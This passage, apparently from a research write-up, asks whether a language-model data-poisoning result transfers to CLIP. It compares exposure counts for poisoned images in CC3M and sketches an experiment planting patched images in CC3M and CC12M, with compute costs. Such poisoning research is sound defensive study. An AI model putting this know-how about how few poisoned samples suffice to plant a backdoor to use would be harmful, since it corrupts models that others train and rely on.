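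The language-model result may not carry over exactly, because CLIP models are often trained on the same images many times. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, Huang and colleagues' copy of CC3M contained about 230 poisoned images, so 30 passes through the data exposed the model to poisoned images about 6,900 times. A model trained on billions of images makes fewer passes, so 230 poisoned images would have less effect if the effect depends on the number of exposures. CLIP's loss also compares each image-text pair with the others in its batch, which next-word prediction does not do.

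A small version of the experiment would be feasible. It would plant the same 100, 250 or 500 patched images in CC3M and CC12M and train three models for each combination of dataset and image count. At the rate of compute use in Huang and colleagues' study, those 18 runs would take about 4,500 GPU-hours, less than the study itself took. Nine runs at 400 million pairs would take 120,000 to 160,000 GPU-hours, which only a well-funded laboratory could devote to a single question about poisoning.
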